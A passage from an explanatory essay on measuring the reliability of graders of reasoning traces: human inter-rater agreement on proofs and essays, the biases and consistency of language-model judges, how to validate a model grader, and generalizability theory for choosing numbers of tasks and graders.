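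Adjudication can still be worthwhile, because a third opinion may protect a student from an eccentric grader. But adjudicated scores are not evidence that the original graders agreed. To find out how reliable the adjudicated scores are, the university could have two separate teams grade and adjudicate the same papers, then compare their final scores. Likewise, when an AI paper reports near-perfect agreement after its graders have resolved their differences, readers need the agreement figure from before they did so.

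### People grading mathematical proofs

Mathematics should be easier to grade than essays, since a proof is supposed to establish its conclusion beyond doubt. Human graders agree well in some studies, but their agreement depends largely on what they have to decide.

For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues asked their 13 judges only whether each proof was correct. A proof passed if it would earn at least five points out of seven, so a small calculation error was acceptable. It failed if it left out long stretches of algebra or assumed that a pattern continued without proving it. Four experienced judges first tried the instructions on about 300 proofs, grading roughly a third of them twice. The researchers then rewrote the unclear parts of the instructions. During the main work, judges could decline to grade a proof or mark their verdict as uncertain. They marked fewer than 3% as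 uncertain.

Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of them. Since 43% of all the proofs in the collection were correct, chance alone would produce agreement of about 51%, which makes kappa roughly 0.80. The researchers also used the agreement rate to estimate how often a judge is wrong. If each judge has a probability *p* of error, and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

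0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*²

This gives *p* = 5%. But a subtle error that fools one judge is more likely to fool another, and then they agree on the wrong verdict. The formula also assumes that judges reject good proofs as often as they accept bad ones, whereas most disagreements arose because a judge had overlooked an error. If all of them had arisen this way, each judge would have missed about 8% of the flawed proofs, even if the judges' errors were independent.

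After several hundred proofs, the judges also began to see a list of possible problems with each proof, written by the model o4-mini. The researchers found no significant change in how often the judges' verdicts matched the model's. The list could still have raised agreement between two judges by pointing them to the same error.

Agreement was much lower when graders had to give marks. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*, Gohr, Lawn and colleagues (2026) collected 65 answers to first-year problems at Imperial College London, written by three experienced students who sometimes included deliberate misconceptions. Expert graders gave each answer two independent marks out of five. The two marks were identical for only 32.3% of the answers and within one mark for 72.3%, so they differed by two or more for over a quarter. Their correlation was 0.49.

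The two studies' agreement rates, 90.4% and 32.3%, are not directly comparable. Two people choosing at random between two labels agree half the time, but with six possible marks they agree one time in six. The answers and instructions also differed. Still, a mark out of five requires graders to judge how serious an error is as well as whether there is one. Gohr and colleagues cite a small study by Moore, in which four mathematics professors graded six proofs. Their marks differed more because they disagreed about how serious mistakes were than because someone had missed one.

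Gohr and colleagues later reviewed every disagreement and settled on a single mark for each. They noted that each grader's marks correlated much more closely with the settled marks, but didn't report those correlations because the settled marks came partly from the graders' own. The same reasoning could have helped the university in Szafran's case avoid its error.

Graders can also disagree about where to draw the line between a pass and a fail. In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), three experts graded proofs for 11 graduate problems in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Five models attempted each problem twice, once with just the question and once with an instruction to reason step by step. The experts scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and each then decided separately which of their own scores to count as correct. The table gives Cohen's kappa for those final verdicts.

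| Experts compared | Question only | Told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Experts 2 and 3 agreed only moderately in both conditions, but quoting their figures alone would be misleading. The changes between columns are also smaller than they look. Each condition had only 55 proofs, and the experts accepted about a quarter of them, so the fall from 0.77 to 0.48 represents only about six more disagreements. Nader and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to partial credit, since one expert may treat a nearly complete proof as correct and another may not.

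Most of this evidence concerns finished solutions. Graders may agree less about raw reasoning traces, with their false starts and corrections.

### Do long or fluent answers hide errors?

Long answers can be hard even for experts to grade. In the graph theory study, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's proofs averaged 3,976 words, and 7,611 when it was told to reason step by step. GPT-5's averaged 243 and 310 words under the same two conditions. The experts said they had trouble finding the main argument in Gemini's answers. However, the study can't show how many errors they missed because of length, since the two models' proofs also differed greatly in quality.

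Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied length more directly in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. They gave 24 working professionals 15 questions adapted from the Watson-Glaser critical thinking test, each with an explanation written by a model. The researchers had planted a wrong conclusion at the end of seven of the explanations. The participants had to say whether the model was right.

| Length of explanation | Wrong explanations caught | 95% confidence interval |
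|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13–42% |
| Medium | 54% | 36–71% |
| Long | 31% | 17–49% |

Participants reading the short and long explanations caught fewer than half of the wrong ones, which is worse than chance. They seem to have trusted the model's conclusion even when it contradicted the steps above it. The advantage of medium length is less certain, because the seven wrong explanations included only two or three of each length, and some may have been easier to catch regardless of length. The longest explanation had 150 words, so the experiment is weak evidence about traces of several thousand. Friedman and colleagues also put the errors only in the conclusion, where a careful reader of a long trace would probably look first.

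None of these studies separated the effect of fluent writing from the effects of length or quality. A researcher could write the same faulty trace in two versions of equal length, one polished and one clumsy, and give each version to different graders. If fewer graders found the error in the polished version, fluency would be the likely reason. Developers can run a similar check on their own graders by planting errors at different points in real traces and counting how many the graders find.

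### Mistakes and differences over standards

If two graders disagree because one overlooked a sign error, somebody should correct the score. But they may both see that a proof skips a step and disagree about whether that matters. A research mathematician might accept the gap because any colleague could fill it, while someone teaching first-year students might fail the proof because she can't tell whether the writer knew how to fill it. Neither has made a mistake, and rereading the proof won't make them agree.

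To tell the two cases apart, a developer can have each grader write down their reasons, show those reasons to the other, and ask both to reconsider separately, which reduces the risk that the more forceful one simply wins the argument. A grader who replies "I missed that" made a mistake. If both still hold their positions, they probably have different standards. Sometimes the graders find that they read an instruction differently and would accept either reading. The developer should then rewrite the instruction and have them grade the affected traces again.

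Suppose two graders judge 200 traces. Both pass 120, both fail 50, and they split on 30. After exchanging reasons, they find that one of them had overlooked an error in 18 of those 30, and they fail all 18. In the other 12, both see the same gap in the argument and still disagree about whether it is acceptable. The developer should report:

- **The original agreement**, which is 170 out of 200, or 85%. Correcting the scores afterwards doesn't change how often the graders agreed.
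- **The mistakes**, which are the 18 overlooked errors. They show how much the result would depend on luck if only one person graded each trace.
- **The result under each standard**, which is a 60% pass rate if gaps of this kind count as failures and 66% if they don't.

Averaging the two scores to get 63% would hide the choice of standard from the people who need to make it. A company that plans to have experts check every argument might use the 66%, while a textbook publisher might prefer the 60%. If a single score is needed, the developer should choose the standard before grading starts and publish it, as Dekoninck and colleagues did with their rule about five points out of seven.

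For legal or medical traces, it also helps to report which graders gave which verdict. If specialists consistently pass a diagnosis that general practitioners fail, the difference may reflect what each group knows or the patients they usually see. A larger panel would not remove this difference, and a majority vote would mostly depend on how many graders the developer had hired from each group.

The developer should also have a third person check some of the 120 traces that both graders passed. Adjudicators normally see only disagreements, so an error that both graders missed would otherwise stay in the results.

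## Can a model replace the human grader?

A program that graded reasoning traces would cost less than a panel of experts, and fatigue wouldn't affect its scores. Testing companies began using programs to score essays long before today's language models existed. Their experience shows that a program's scores can match human scores even when it doesn't measure the qualities that human graders assess.

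### Scoring essays by counting

In 1966 Ellis Page, an American educational psychologist, described a program called Project Essay Grade. Computers of the time couldn't follow an argument, so the program measured features such as an essay's length and number of commas. Page then looked for the combination of these features that best predicted the scores human judges had given a sample of essays. On new essays, the program's scores correlated with the judges' scores about as well as the judges' scores correlated with each other.

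Page used countable features of an essay, such as commas, to approximate the qualities that judges care about. He called the features "proxes", for approximations, and the qualities "trins", for intrinsic. Students with more to say tend to write longer essays, so length can predict a judge's score even if the judge gives no credit for length.

In 1999 the testing organisation ETS began using a program called e-rater alongside a human grader to score essays for the GMAT, a business school admissions test. Later versions checked grammar and looked for parts such as a thesis, main points and a conclusion, but an essay can have all these parts in the right order and still argue badly.

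Such a program works only while the features it counts correlate with the qualities that matter. That correlation can disappear if students learn what the program counts, or if the program is used on a different group of writers. Since language models write fluently whether or not they reason well, such features would barely separate sound traces from unsound ones.

A language model can take in far more of an argument than e-rater could. But we can't tell from its scores alone whether it is judging the argument or something that usually accompanies a good argument.

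### Agreement on critical thinking, skill by skill

In *Toward LLM-supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills*, Peczuh, Ashok Kumar and colleagues had seven graduate students score six skills from 0 to 4 in 500 argumentative essays by American school pupils. The researchers then tried several models as graders. The best was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that they trained on some of the scored essays. It beat the much larger GPT-5, which they gave only instructions and a few examples.

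The table uses Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two graders.

| Skill | Four human graders (alpha) | Trained model and humans (alpha) | Trained model and humans (exact agreement) | Essays at the commonest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining several sources | 1.00 | 0.74 | 78% | 57% |
| Evaluating the strength of evidence | 0.68 | 0.23 | 77% | 73% |
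| Using counterarguments | 0.70 | 0.32 | 47% | 46% |
| Relying on facts over opinions | 0.57 | 0.56 | 49% | 34% |
| Drawing conclusions | 0.75 | 0.38 | 61% | 60% |
| Avoiding logical fallacies | 0.79 | 0.41 | 50% | 46% |

The human figures come from only ten essays, so the perfect score for combining sources is less impressive than it looks. The model also did best on that skill, where the lower levels depend mainly on whether an essay cites no sources or just one. On evaluating evidence, it gave the same level as the human for 77% of essays, but mostly because it gave almost every essay the most common level, so a company could advertise that 77% for a grader that hardly evaluates evidence.

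Removing the descriptions of the levels from the model's instructions made almost no difference (an overall alpha of 0.60 instead of 0.61). The model had apparently learned from the scored essays which levels people tended to give, much as Page's program did. For skills missing from its training examples, alpha was about 0.42 with the descriptions and close to zero without them. In one documented error, the model scored an essay about exploring Venus too highly because it gave too much weight to the number of citations and missed contradictions in the conclusion.

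*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could replace one person in a group of graders without lowering the group's agreement. The study used 631 answers by students at German universities, who had researched questions in economics or medicine online. Two to five people had scored each answer. For 91 of 103 criteria, at least one combination of model and instructions maintained or raised agreement.

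That is a best-case result. For each criterion, the researchers tried about 200 combinations of model, instructions and replaced grader, and only 14.6% of all attempts avoided lowering agreement. They also chose the best combinations and measured their success on the same answers, so some may have succeeded by chance.

The human graders also often agreed too little to be a demanding standard for a model. Their agreement was at least tentatively acceptable on 32 of the 72 medical criteria but only five of the 31 economic ones. Their alpha was 0.04 on whether answers about saving energy reached a clear conclusion, so replacing a grader with a model could hardly lower agreement there. Higher agreement would not prove that the model was right, either. If the model replaced the only grader who had understood an answer, the group would agree more, but its grades would be wrong more often.

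### Grading proofs

Mathematical proofs give a model grader a clearer standard to apply. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, built a grader from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it each problem, the proof to grade, a correct solution and grading guidelines. Fourteen public models attempted 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and human experts graded the same proofs. The correlation between the grader's average score for each model and the experts' average was 0.96 on the easier half of the problems and 0.93 on the harder half. Across 170 of Google's internal systems, the correlation on the harder half was 0.87.

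The results were much worse when models had to sort individual proofs into four categories, from correct to incorrect. The most accurate, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the experts on 54% of 1,000 proofs, where guessing would give about 25%. These graders had no correct solution or grading guidelines, so the two experiments differ in more than one way. But even with both, Luong and colleagues' grader sometimes missed serious logical errors or marked down correct proofs that took an unusual approach. The researchers recommend that people check individual grades.

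Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested newer models as graders on 200 of those 1,000 proofs. Grayzel gave each model a correct solution and checked whether the model passed the same proofs as the experts.

| Grader | Agreement with experts | Cohen's kappa | Cost of 200 grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.32 |
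| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 0.66 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.57 | $0.71 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | 0 | $0 |

The differences among the top four are small enough to be due to chance, so developers who have correct solutions to give the grader may not need an expensive model for pass-or-fail decisions. However, the two expensive models ranked the proofs somewhat more like the experts did. Grayzel doesn't recommend any one cheap model, because their order kept changing. DeepSeek was the best of the three cheap models on the full set of 1,000 proofs, and Gemma was the worst on that set but the best on a different one.

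Some of the disagreement came from the scale. The experts could use every score from 0 to 7, but the models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, which left no middle score for a proof that was mostly right but incomplete. On the full set, all three cheap models passed 45 proofs that the experts had failed, and the experts had given 32 of those a 4 or a 5.

In a university course, a grader also has to apply the teacher's standards. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had a graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a system built from OpenAI's small o3-mini model each grade 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question at Princeton. The two assistants gave the same grade for solution quality 87% of the time, while the model and the graduate assistant did so 67% of the time. On the last part, which depended on the earlier ones, the assistants agreed on 93%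 of answers, and the model agreed with either of them on 33%.

When the assistants disagreed, one had often missed an error. The model frequently found real errors, but rated them as more serious than the assistants did. It also took marks off for skipping steps that the course allowed students to skip, and sometimes for solving the problem differently from the instructor. Some of this harshness might disappear if the instructions listed the course's conventions, such as which steps students may skip. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using such a model to point out possible problems and leaving the grade to a person.

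### Why good averages can hide bad grades

Luong and colleagues' grader could rank models well while misjudging many proofs, because random errors mostly cancel out when each model's score is an average over 30 problems.

For example, imagine that a grader's errors on single proofs have a standard deviation of 2 points on the seven-point scale, which is enough to turn many passes into failures. If the errors are independent, the typical error in an average of 30 proofs is only 2 / √30, or about 0.37 points. The correlation with the experts' averages is then:

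correlation = spread of the experts' averages / √(spread² + 0.37²)

If the experts' average scores for the models have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the correlation is 0.96. If the models are more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.6, the correlation falls to 0.85, although the grader is as accurate as before. This may partly explain the lower correlation for Google's internal systems. They were probably more alike than the public models, whose scores on the harder problems ranged from 3% to 66%.

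Like some versions of the ICC, correlation also ignores constant harshness, which leaves the ranking unchanged but can turn a pass into a fail.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that depend on who wrote the proof. If a grader gives higher marks for one model's style, it may overrate that model on all 30 problems, and the model's average will be too high. A developer ranking models can therefore tolerate many random errors but should worry about this kind of bias, while a student who receives only one grade has reason to worry about both.

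### How model graders differ from people

A model grader can repeat its own grades far more closely than most people could, as one did in the SWE Atlas project. Baumartz and colleagues had some of their graders score every answer five times and also found high consistency on average. Grading was less consistent on proofs. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with the experts ranged from 83% to 88% over four runs on the same 200 proofs, though Grayzel notes that different companies hosted the model, which may have added to the variation.

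Model graders can also react to things that a careful person would ignore. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had models choose the better of two answers, then swapped the order of the answers. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its choice 32% of the time. MiniMax-M2.7, a much more accurate model, still did so 14.7% of the time. Padding that lengthened an answer without changing its quality also swayed the stronger models less, but it still had some effect. A developer can deal with the order problem by running each comparison in both orders and counting a changed choice as a tie.

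The wording of the instructions can also affect a model's grades. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made small changes to the instructions of seven model graders, such as adding typing errors or replacing a few words with synonyms. No grader met their standard for consistency on every criterion. For instance, GPT-4o was stable when it rated the fluency of summaries, but the smaller GPT-4o-mini was not. More detailed instructions usually made the graders more stable.

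A grader may also favour its own work or that of a related model. Grayzel tested this by having DeepSeek-V4-Flash grade proofs by three models, including an older DeepSeek model. Its pass rate was lower than the experts' for all three, by 2.8 percentage points for the older DeepSeek model and by 4.8 and 6.9 points for the other two. The smaller gap for the related model is consistent with favouritism, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. To test for favouritism properly, a developer would need a lot of work by each model, all of it also graded by humans.

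### Consistent and wrong

Choi and colleagues used item response theory, which testing companies use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In their version, the quality of a piece of work replaces ability, and each wording of the grader's instructions replaces a question. This let them estimate how much of the variation in a grader's scores came from stable differences between pieces of work.

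Some of the graders rated images that other AI systems had made or edited. Their reliability was 0.80 to 0.96, well above the usual minimum of 0.70, yet their scores barely correlated with people's scores. The graders consistently measured something, but apparently not what people meant by quality. A grader of reasoning traces could make the same mistake if it rewarded every trace that ended with "let me check this", whether or not the check was any good.

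A low reliability figure can also be misleading. For *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten points that a complete answer should contain. Zhu deliberately left out some points, often adding a sentence on the same topic that said something else. Zhu therefore knew the correct verdict on every point in advance.

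Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which points each answer contained. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, its scores had an internal consistency of 0.522, which is normally considered poor, but a perfect grader would have had almost the same figure, 0.523. Internal consistency depended mostly on how much the answers differed in quality. In simulations, Zhu kept the grader's error rate at 4.7% and changed only the set of answers, and internal consistency ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu therefore objects to Choi and colleagues' view that a model can't serve as a grader if its reliability is below 0.7.

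Comparing the model's verdicts with the correct ones was much more informative. The model gave credit for 10.4% of the points that were missing and denied it for only 0.1% of those that were present, so it was too lenient. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer would know which points to rewrite.

### Why a panel of models adds so little

On the first 200 proofs, a majority vote of the three cheap models agreed with the experts 85.5% of the time, less than GPT-OSS-120B alone, and cost about five times as much. Adding graders is an obvious remedy for mistakes when the graders are human, and Grayzel had expected the vote to be the safest choice.

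A majority vote helps when graders make different mistakes. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. But if they all miss the same subtle error, the majority will too. The table uses Yang and colleagues' formula to show what happens when the graders' errors have a correlation of 0.7.

| Number of graders | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, errors correlated at 0.7 |
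|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 80.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 80.7% |

Yang and colleagues found that repeated votes from the same model had correlations of 0.66 to 0.97. Using five votes instead of one raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of models from different companies also did worse than independent graders would have. Yang and colleagues don't establish why, but such models learn from much of the same text, and these received the same instructions.

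A panel can still help a developer choose which mistakes to risk. On Grayzel's full set of 1,000 proofs, the experts also passed 74% of the proofs that a majority of the models passed. When Grayzel required all three models to pass a proof, that figure rose to 86%. However, the panel then passed only 78% of the proofs that the experts had passed, compared with 91% under majority voting. The stricter rule makes sense if accepting a false proof would do more harm than an unnecessary check.

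Adding a person may help more than adding another model. In the Princeton study, the assistants sometimes missed errors and the model exaggerated them, so each could correct the other.

### How to validate a model grader

A company that wants a model to grade traces from its legal assistant should first specify every part of the grader, including the model version, the instructions, the scale and any reference answer. It should also set a rule for replies that its software can't read. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the software counted an unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A, and nobody recorded how often that happened. Zhu's 30 unusable replies all came from three of the fifteen questions. A company that dropped such replies without reporting it could leave out the questions that cause its grader the most trouble.

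Two lawyers should independently grade a random sample of real traces without seeing the model's grades. The company can use part of the sample to improve the instructions, but it needs to keep the rest for a final test. For example, Grayzel noticed that the unanimous rule had done best and predicted that it would also win on 600 proofs not yet used, but it only tied with the other voting rules.

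The company should compare the model with the lawyers separately for each criterion and report the full table of counts. It should also report how well the lawyers agree with each other and how well a grader would do by always giving the most common score. An overall figure can hide poor agreement on a single criterion. At Princeton, the model and the graduate assistant agreed on every grade for the first part of the question, but not for the last part. If the model identifies the relevant law as well as the lawyers do but can't judge whether a trace deals fairly with opposing arguments, people should keep grading how traces handle those arguments.

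A random sample may contain few serious mistakes, so the lawyers can plant some by changing one step in each of several sound traces, for example by removing an exception to a rule or citing a case that a higher court has overturned. They should put some errors early and others late, and some in longer or more polished versions of the same trace. They should also include unchanged traces to see how often the model rejects good work.

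We can then use the two error rates to estimate what the grader would do in practice. Suppose it catches 90% of unsound traces and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones, and the assistant writes 1,000 traces, of which 100 are unsound.

| | Grader passes | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **900 sound traces** | 855 | 45 |
| **100 unsound traces** | 10 | 90 |

The grader's pass rate is 86.5%, not far from the true 90%, but a third of its rejections are wrong. That is acceptable if a lawyer reviews every rejection, but not if the company automatically disciplines whoever approved the work. The company also needs enough planted errors for precise estimates. If a grader catches 45 out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 79% to 96%. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the company still needs the sample of real traces.

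**Checking again after changes.** A newer or larger grader is not always better. When Yang and colleagues moved from the smallest Qwen3 model to one almost twenty times its size, accuracy rose from 46% to 68% on one set of comparisons but went from 78% to 77% on another. No MiniMax release was reliably more or less accurate than the one before it. The company should therefore repeat the test on the same human-graded traces whenever it changes the grading model or its instructions. It also needs fresh human grades when the legal assistant changes, because a new assistant may make kinds of mistakes that the grader hasn't been tested on.

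If the pass rate rises in the month that the company replaces its grader, the company should have the new grader score the previous month's traces too. Otherwise it can't tell whether the legal assistant has improved or the new grader is more lenient.

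## How many tasks, graders and repeated runs does a dependable score need?

A company that has validated its model grader still doesn't know whether its AI legal assistant would have scored about the same on a different set of cases, since the assistant may have been lucky with the ones it got. Examiners have the same problem with a student who writes only one essay. In 1972 Lee Cronbach and three colleagues published a book on generalizability theory, a method for comparing the error from tasks with the error from graders. A researcher can use it to decide whether to pay for more tasks, more graders or more repeated attempts.

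### Dividing up the variation in scores

In *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (2000) explains the method with a science test that California gave in 1989–90. Students spent about 15 minutes at each of five stations. At one they worked out which materials conduct electricity, and at another they tested lake water to find out why fish were dying. Three trained graders each gave every student a score from 0 to 4 for the written answers at each station.

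Because every grader scored every student on every task, a researcher can divide the variance of the scores into seven parts, called variance components.

| Component | What it reflects | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Some students do better than others across all tasks and graders | 0.298 |
| Task | Some tasks are harder for everyone | 0.092 |
| Grader | Some graders are stricter with everyone | 0.003 |
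| Student × task | One student does better with rocks, another with circuits | 0.493 |
| Student × grader | One grader consistently rates a student higher than other graders do | 0.000 |
| Task × grader | A grader is stricter on one task than on another | 0.002 |
| Residual | Everything else, including disagreement about one student's answer to one task | 0.148 |

The examiners wanted to measure the differences between students, but the student-by-task component is much larger. If they only want to rank the students, a hard task or a strict grader does no harm, because it affects everyone equally. The student-by-task, student-by-grader and residual components can put students in the wrong order. They shrink when the examiners average over more tasks or graders:

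relative coefficient = V(student) / [V(student) + V(student × task) / tasks + V(student × grader) / graders + V(residual) / (tasks × graders)]

Here V is the variance component for a single task and a single grader, and "tasks" and "graders" are the numbers of each the examiners plan to use. The coefficient is roughly the correlation we would expect between the students' scores on this test and their scores on a second test of the same size with new tasks and graders.

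With five tasks and three graders, the California coefficient is 0.298 / (0.298 + 0.099 + 0.000 + 0.010), or 0.73. With ten tasks and one grader, it is 0.82. The ten-task test is more dependable even though it needs only 10 gradings per student instead of 15. With five tasks, even an unlimited number of graders would raise the coefficient only to 0.75.

### Why tasks matter more than trained graders

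The California results are typical. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) analysed the same test and four other data sets, two of them from the American military. In each data set, two or three graders scored everyone on every task. The last column shows roughly how many tasks a ranking would need to reach a coefficient of 0.80, a common minimum for important decisions about individuals.

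| People tested | Tasks | Person × task, share of total variance | Tasks needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 pupils | Hands-on science experiments, scored from notebooks | 82% | 23 |
| 105 pupils | Three mathematics problems with written explanations | 49% | 15 |
| 120 pupils | The five California science stations | 48% | 8 |
| 26 Navy machinist's mates | 11 engine-room jobs | 60% | 17 |
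| 150 Marine riflemen | 35 jobs, such as first aid and measuring distances on a map | 55% | 35 |

Apart from the residual, the variance components involving graders were zero or negligible in all five. Shavelson and his colleagues concluded that a dependable score needs more than a handful of tasks but may need only one well-trained grader.

In one experiment, pupils used batteries, bulbs and wires to work out what was inside each of six "mystery boxes". The boxes were all variations on one problem, but the pupils who succeeded with one box were often not the ones who succeeded with another. This weakens the objection, made by supporters of such tests, that the tasks might be too different from each other.

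But most pupils in the 1993 analysis attempted each task only once, so a pupil who did badly with the rocks might have been weak at geology or might have had a bad quarter of an hour. The study could separate these explanations only for 26 pupils, who did two science tasks in May and again in October. Lasting differences in which task suited which pupil accounted for 32% of the variance. Another 59% came from pupils doing better on one task in May and on the other in October. With only the May results, the researchers would have attributed the combined 91% to the tasks.

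Cronbach and three other specialists pointed this out in 1997. Two years later the original researchers published a reanalysis, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, which accepted the criticism and concluded that both kinds of variation were large. If pupils have stable strengths, examiners can sort tasks into types and include some of each. That won't help with performance that varies from day to day, but setting more tasks helps with both. The correction makes these figures weaker evidence that reasoning is tied to a subject.

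### How can grader error be small when graders disagree?

College teachers using AAC&U's broad VALUE rubric gave identical scores only 36% of the time, but graders can often disagree on exact scores even when grader variance components are near zero. Linn, Burton and colleagues (1995) found both in one project, reported in *Generalizability of New Standards Project 1993 Pilot Study Tasks in Mathematics*. On nearly all the longer tasks, graders gave the same score on a four-point scale 60% to 75% of the time, yet the variance between graders was never above 0.015.

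The grader component only measures whether some graders are stricter than others overall. If two graders disagree on a third of the answers, and each is the harsher one in half of those cases, the component is zero. Their disagreements go into the residual, which ranged from 0.113 to 0.297 in Linn and colleagues' data. The formula divides the residual by both the number of tasks and the number of graders, so examiners who add tasks to reduce error from the student-by-task component also average out many of the graders' disagreements.

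Grader error tends to be small only under good conditions, such as trained graders, clear scoring rules and a shared set of tasks. In Linn and colleagues' project, graders had to match the agreed scores on 16 of 20 practice answers before their scores counted. Brennan notes that graders tend to agree well when everyone does the same tasks and the scoring rules are well defined, and less well on portfolios, in which each student submits different work. The VALUE rubric likewise has to cover all kinds of assignments in every subject. Researchers in 1912 and 1913 found that teachers without common rules gave a wide range of grades to essays and geometry answers.

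Good agreement between graders can also make a score look more dependable than it is. In the California data, two graders' scores for the same task would correlate at about 0.84:

(0.298 + 0.493) / (0.298 + 0.493 + 0.148) = 0.84

But a student's scores on two different tasks, each with a different grader, would correlate at only 0.298 / 0.939, or 0.32. The graders largely agreed about how good an answer was, but one answer was weak evidence of how well the student would do on other tasks. A paper that reports only how well its graders agreed gives the equivalent of the 0.84 and omits the equivalent of the 0.32.

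### An invented example with language models

Suppose a developer wants to rank several language models by the soundness of their reasoning traces. In a trial, the variance is 0.30 between models, 0.60 for model by task, 0.02 for model by grader and 0.30 for the residual. These numbers are invented. With five tasks and one grader, the coefficient is:

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.60/5 + 0.02/1 + 0.30/5) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60

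The developer can afford 20 gradings per model and could use them in three ways. The last column shows the results if graders have stronger preferences for particular models, raising the model-by-grader component from 0.02 to 0.15.

| Design | Gradings per model | Coefficient, model × grader = 0.02 | Coefficient, model × grader = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks, 1 grader | 5 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 5 tasks, 4 graders who each grade everything | 20 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
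| 20 tasks, 1 grader | 20 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 20 tasks, shared out among 4 graders | 20 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

When graders' preferences are mild, adding tasks works much better than adding graders, as it did in California. When preferences are strong, 20 tasks with one grader give a slightly less dependable score than five tasks with four graders, because adding tasks doesn't reduce the effect of one grader's favouritism. Even with unlimited tasks, the dependability of scores from a single grader with strong preferences could not exceed 0.67 (0.30 / 0.45).

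Dividing the tasks among the graders is best in both cases. Each grader takes five tasks and grades every model's trace on them, so a strict grader lowers every model's score equally. The developer should also have all four graders score a few of the same traces, since otherwise nobody can estimate how much the graders disagree.

### Are model graders more like the strong or the weak case?

For model graders, the model-by-grader component is often too large to ignore. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had nine models grade answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from several benchmarks. On those from MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots, the highest coefficient that a single grader could reach with unlimited questions was 0.60. Anand had deliberately included a weak grader and an outdated one. With only the six current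 graders, this limit rose to 0.80, and it took five graders to reach 0.80 with 30 questions. On the other three sets of questions, the six-grader limits were between 0.83 and 0.93.

Better instructions helped more than a larger panel. When Anand gave the graders MT-Bench's instructions, its scale from 1 to 10 and its reference answers, the number of graders needed to reach 0.80 fell from 18 to three in a matched comparison. Asking graders to pick the better of two answers almost removed the limit, but an answer then won 8.6 percentage points more often if it came first. Developers should therefore try to improve the grading method before they pay for more graders.

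*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) tested dividing the grading among several models. Five models answered MT-Bench's 80 questions and graded each other's answers and their own. With five gradings per question, using one randomly chosen model as the only grader put a different model first than the whole panel's ranking did 51% of the time. Rotating the graders reduced this to 20% with the same number of gradings.

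The best way to spend an evaluation budget can differ sharply between benchmarks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed a safety benchmark on which three models judged 141 responses. Differences between the graders accounted for 43.8% of the error variance in the average score. That share is high partly because the average covered many responses but only three graders. Using three graders and three wordings of the instructions, instead of one of each, would roughly halve the standard error at nine times the cost. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that needs no grader, most of the error came from the choice of questions.

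Error bars that account only for the choice of questions can therefore be far too narrow. In Messing's safety example and another on political opinions, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Adding questions makes the problem worse, because the error bars keep shrinking while the error from the choice of grader stays the same.

Model graders can also have a larger residual than people. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) had two trained teachers and seven models score 120 texts by 30 students of Chinese. On the emails, the residual was 0.088 for the teachers and 0.396 for the models. A test with two stories and two emails would have a coefficient of 0.81 with two human graders and 0.71 with two models. The models ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet,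 and current ones may well be more consistent.

### Are repeated runs worth paying for?

Examiners can rarely give a student the same test ten times, but developers can easily rerun a model. Having the grader score the same trace again reduces error from inconsistent grading, while having the tested model attempt the same task again reduces error from variation between its attempts.

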